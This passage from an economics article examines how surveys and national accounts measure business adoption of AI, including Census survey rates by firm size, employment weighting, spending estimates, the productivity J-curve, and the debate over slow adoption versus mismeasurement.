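Under the second wording, the rate rose from 17.3 percent of firms in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms have the highest rates, but the smallest firms have higher rates than those slightly bigger. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated the rates below from the Census Bureau's data by averaging the six surveys up to October 4.

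| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Changes in a survey's sample can look like changes in adoption. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies giving up AI, as their adoption rate fell from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* shows that the survey began using a new sample of businesses on July 14, so part of the drop may reflect different firms answering. The sample changed again after July 26, 2026, during the latest rise. That rise was already well under way, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported rates of 17 to 20 percent between December and May.

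Other surveys give much higher figures for the same months. Allen compares the BTOS with two of them.

| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Result, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Businesses | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of workers employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

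Weighting firms by employment can greatly change an adoption rate. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and 99 firms with 10 employees each do not, 1 percent of firms use AI, but about half of all workers work at a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. Allen thinks differences of this kind explain much of the gap between the surveys.

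Differences in weighting probably explain less than a quarter of the gap between the BTOS and the executive survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used a special BTOS supplement to calculate the rate of AI use with and without employment weights for the months around the end of 2025. Weighting by employment raised the rate from 18 to 32 percent, which covers 14 of the 60 points between the unweighted rate and the executive survey's 78 percent. The rest must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. A BTOS respondent may think occasional chatbot use is too minor to report, while executives may know more about their firms or feel pressure to look modern.

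Eurostat's survey of AI use excludes enterprises with fewer than ten employees, whereas 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five. An EU rate is therefore comparable only with BTOS rates for firms of ten or more employees, and only if the two questions cover the same technologies and period.

### From using AI to investing in it

A firm that reports using AI in the BTOS may have anything from a $20 subscription to a $20 million system. Evidence on how much firms use AI suggests that most are closer to the subscription. In the Census supplement, 57 percent of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In the survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week.

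*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The American part is the executive survey that gave the 78 percent figure, so the two high adoption rates are not independent. The paper dates from early 2026 and covers a period when AI models were much weaker than they are now.

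Data on what users pay would be more useful than either kind of survey. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate that sellers of AI applications, models, tools and cloud computing took in about $72 billion worldwide in 2025, far less than the $180 billion that producers spent on AI chips. They also estimate that businesses paid an extra $110 billion for AI features in existing software, such as Microsoft's office programs, and $24 billion for AI agents inside such software. Including both raises user spending to $206 billion, more than the chips cost. Whether users spent more than producers therefore depends mostly on whether paying more for a familiar program counts as buying AI.

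Most of that user spending would not count as investment, because national accounts treat subscriptions as running costs. Suppose an insurer pays $10 million a year to run a claims model on a cloud company's servers. The accounts record the servers as the cloud company's investment and record no investment by the insurer. If the insurer bought the same servers, AI investment would appear to have spread to insurance, even though the insurer used AI no more than before. The claim that only AI producers invest can therefore be right about who owns the equipment even when other companies use it.

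Bontadini and colleagues measure the share of American income that goes to the owners of software, computers and related research. This share has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly in industries that produce software and only modestly elsewhere. The gap between the two groups narrows appreciably when they treat other industries' cloud payments as rent on capital. The adjustment cannot separate AI from ordinary cloud services, and the data end in 2024, so the results are better evidence about software in general than about the current boom.

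The 2025 SNA will correct only part of the problem. If a business signs a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware and bears the operating risk, the hardware will count as that business's investment, but pay-per-use access to AI models, the usual arrangement, will still count as a running cost.

Falling prices can also make users' spending understate their use of AI. Bontadini and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.39 between software and other inputs, using data from 12 countries that end in 2019. At that elasticity, if the price of software halved relative to other inputs, firms would use about 31 percent more of it relative to those inputs but spend about a third less on it relative to them. If AI behaved the same way, its share of users' budgets could shrink while they used more of it. AI may replace other inputs more easily than older software did, in which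 case spending would follow use more closely.

### Unmeasured investment and the productivity J-curve

Users also make investments that no series records, because statisticians mostly count retraining staff, cleaning up data and redesigning how work passes between people as running costs. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the result a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips, because workers are building something that statisticians don't count, and then rises steeply when the firm starts to benefit.

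In a hypothetical firm with 100 workers and no purchased inputs, 10 workers spend a year redesigning the work.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making products | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Sales | $10 million | $9 million | $12 million |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Unmeasured investment, valued at the sales given up | None | $1 million | None |
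| **Output per worker including that investment** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** | **$120,000** |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 33 percent. With the unmeasured investment included, productivity stays level and then rises by 20 percent. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth during the redesign and overstate it afterward. They also show no AI investment by this firm, although it gave up $1 million of sales to adopt AI.

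The distortion in measured productivity growth depends on how fast unmeasured investment grows. If the firm always kept 10 workers on redesign, measured productivity would always be 10 percent too low, but its growth rate would be correct. The J-curve is therefore most likely to mislead when adoption is speeding up or slowing down.

The argument can also excuse almost any disappointing figure, since weak productivity might always be a temporary dip. Evidence that firms are reorganizing would make it more convincing. A firm in the dip should notice that its sales per worker have fallen, yet nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no change. Most firms had probably not begun reorganizing on a large scale by early 2026. Surveys that ask about money and staff time would show more. The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence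 adoption research 2026* (2026) covers whether firms use AI, how much they spend on it, and what share of their staff use it.

The OECD's country estimates cannot show whether AI investment has spread beyond AI producers, even though they cover AI spending on training and organizational capital by every kind of employer. For most items, the method assumes this spread by applying one patent-based AI share to a whole country. If AI made up 20 percent of a country's software patents, the method would count 20 percent of software spending as AI investment in hospitals, banks and AI companies alike. If the AI companies then filed more AI patents, estimated AI investment by hospitals would rise too, even if no hospital had bought any AI.

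### Slow adoption or missing statistics

The two leading explanations for AI's small effect on GDP and productivity are that firms have been slow to use AI and that national accounts fail to show what it produces.

The case for slow adoption starts from how technologies create value. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the economy-wide gain by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI affected 5 percent of work and cut the cost of that work by a quarter, the total gain would be about 1.25 percent, or just over 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Soto and colleagues add that faster work on one task may not help a firm whose bottleneck is elsewhere. A firm gains little from a programmer writing code 10 percent faster if the code then waits for review.

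Their data fit this account. Productivity has grown faster in industries that are more exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but this was also true before the boom. Soto and colleagues conclude that the economy is still in a buildout phase and note that productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies lagged investment by years. Slow adoption was also a puzzle before generative AI. In *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth* (2023), the Productivity Institute asked why most British firms took so long to adopt digital tools that a productive minority already used.

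Korinek and McKelvey accept that slow adoption is almost certainly part of the explanation, but they argue that the AI sector is also hard to see in the national accounts. Its activity is scattered across many industries, and most of its output is used to make other products, so its value is included in their prices. Prices for a given quality of AI fall nearly as fast as output rises, so revenue grows far less than the amount of work AI does. They estimate that if all the quality improvement had passed into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

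They present these numbers as an upper bound, and the true effect is probably much smaller because of how GDP is calculated. Suppose an insurer buys $10 million of AI services and sells $100 million of insurance. The AI company adds $10 million of value and the insurer adds $90 million. If statisticians decided that the AI service was twice as good as the year before, they would raise the AI company's real output to $20 million. They would also raise the insurer's real inputs to $20 million, which would cut its real value added to $80 million and leave the total at $100 million.

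A better price index for AI would mostly move measured growth from the industries that use AI to the industry that sells it. It would raise GDP only where AI is a final product, such as a household subscription, an export or an investment in a new model. If AI helped an insurer improve its service and statisticians missed the improvement, GDP would be too low, but the error would be in the price index for insurance.

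Researchers also disagree about the size of the quality adjustment. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that prices fall 94 percent a year, while Bontadini and colleagues estimate 38.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 14 to 56 percent. Bontadini's team follows the launch prices of leading models, not the cheapest model at each level of performance. Their rate would cut the growth of real inference output from about 39-fold a year to about fourfold. However, their method divides each model's price by its score on a capability index, which treats a score of 150 as 15 percent better than 130 even though the scale has no natural zero.

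Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier research finding that mismeasurement of the internet was real but too small to explain weak productivity growth, and they do not claim that the accounts currently misstate GDP by much. They are concerned about what happens if AI becomes a general substitute for workers. Better computer chips still needed people to use them, which limited how much output the statistics could miss. That limit would weaken if AI could do the work alone. Their argument therefore gives little reason to believe a large AI boom is already hidden in GDP.

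The premise that AI has had little visible effect is also open to question. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI already has a material effect on official American productivity figures. According to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk on the work, software and software research accounted for half of the 2 percent average annual growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2024, and for half of the 1.2-point rise in the growth rate from the preceding five years. These figures cover all software and start five years before ChatGPT, so they support the claim that AI has had a large effect only if the whole software boom counts as part of AI's development.

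### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Researchers cannot use official productivity figures to decide between slow adoption and mismeasurement, because the two sides disagree about whether those figures are accurate. Comparing productivity in industries with high and low exposure to AI has the same weakness. Evidence from outside the national accounts would be more useful.

| Evidence | Expected if adoption is slow | Expected if the accounts miss the gains |
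|---|---|---|
| AI use by industry | Low outside software and a few other industries | High in industries whose measured output is flat |
| Countable output per hour, such as insurance claims settled | Little change | Faster growth than official productivity |
| Executives' reports on their own firms | Little effect | Gains that do not appear in official figures |

Of these kinds of evidence, only surveys of executives are available on a large scale, and they suggest slow adoption. Executives judge their firms from orders, costs and staffing, not from the government's price indexes, so an error in those indexes cannot explain why nine in ten saw no effect. Their answers could still miss quality improvements that customers get without paying more.

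For the first kind, Brookings proposes an index of generative AI use built from the records of AI providers, which already count the tokens each customer processes. The providers would report totals by industry and region without identifying customers. The index would measure how much firms use AI, which the BTOS doesn't, but it would need to be adjusted for AI answers getting longer from year to year.

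On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the following three years and to cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Once the three years have passed, the employment forecasts should be easier to check than the productivity forecast, because statisticians count workers much more reliably than they measure the real output of an insurer or a law firm. But a change of 0.7 percent over three years is too small to detect in national employment figures, so a check would have to compare firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that do not.
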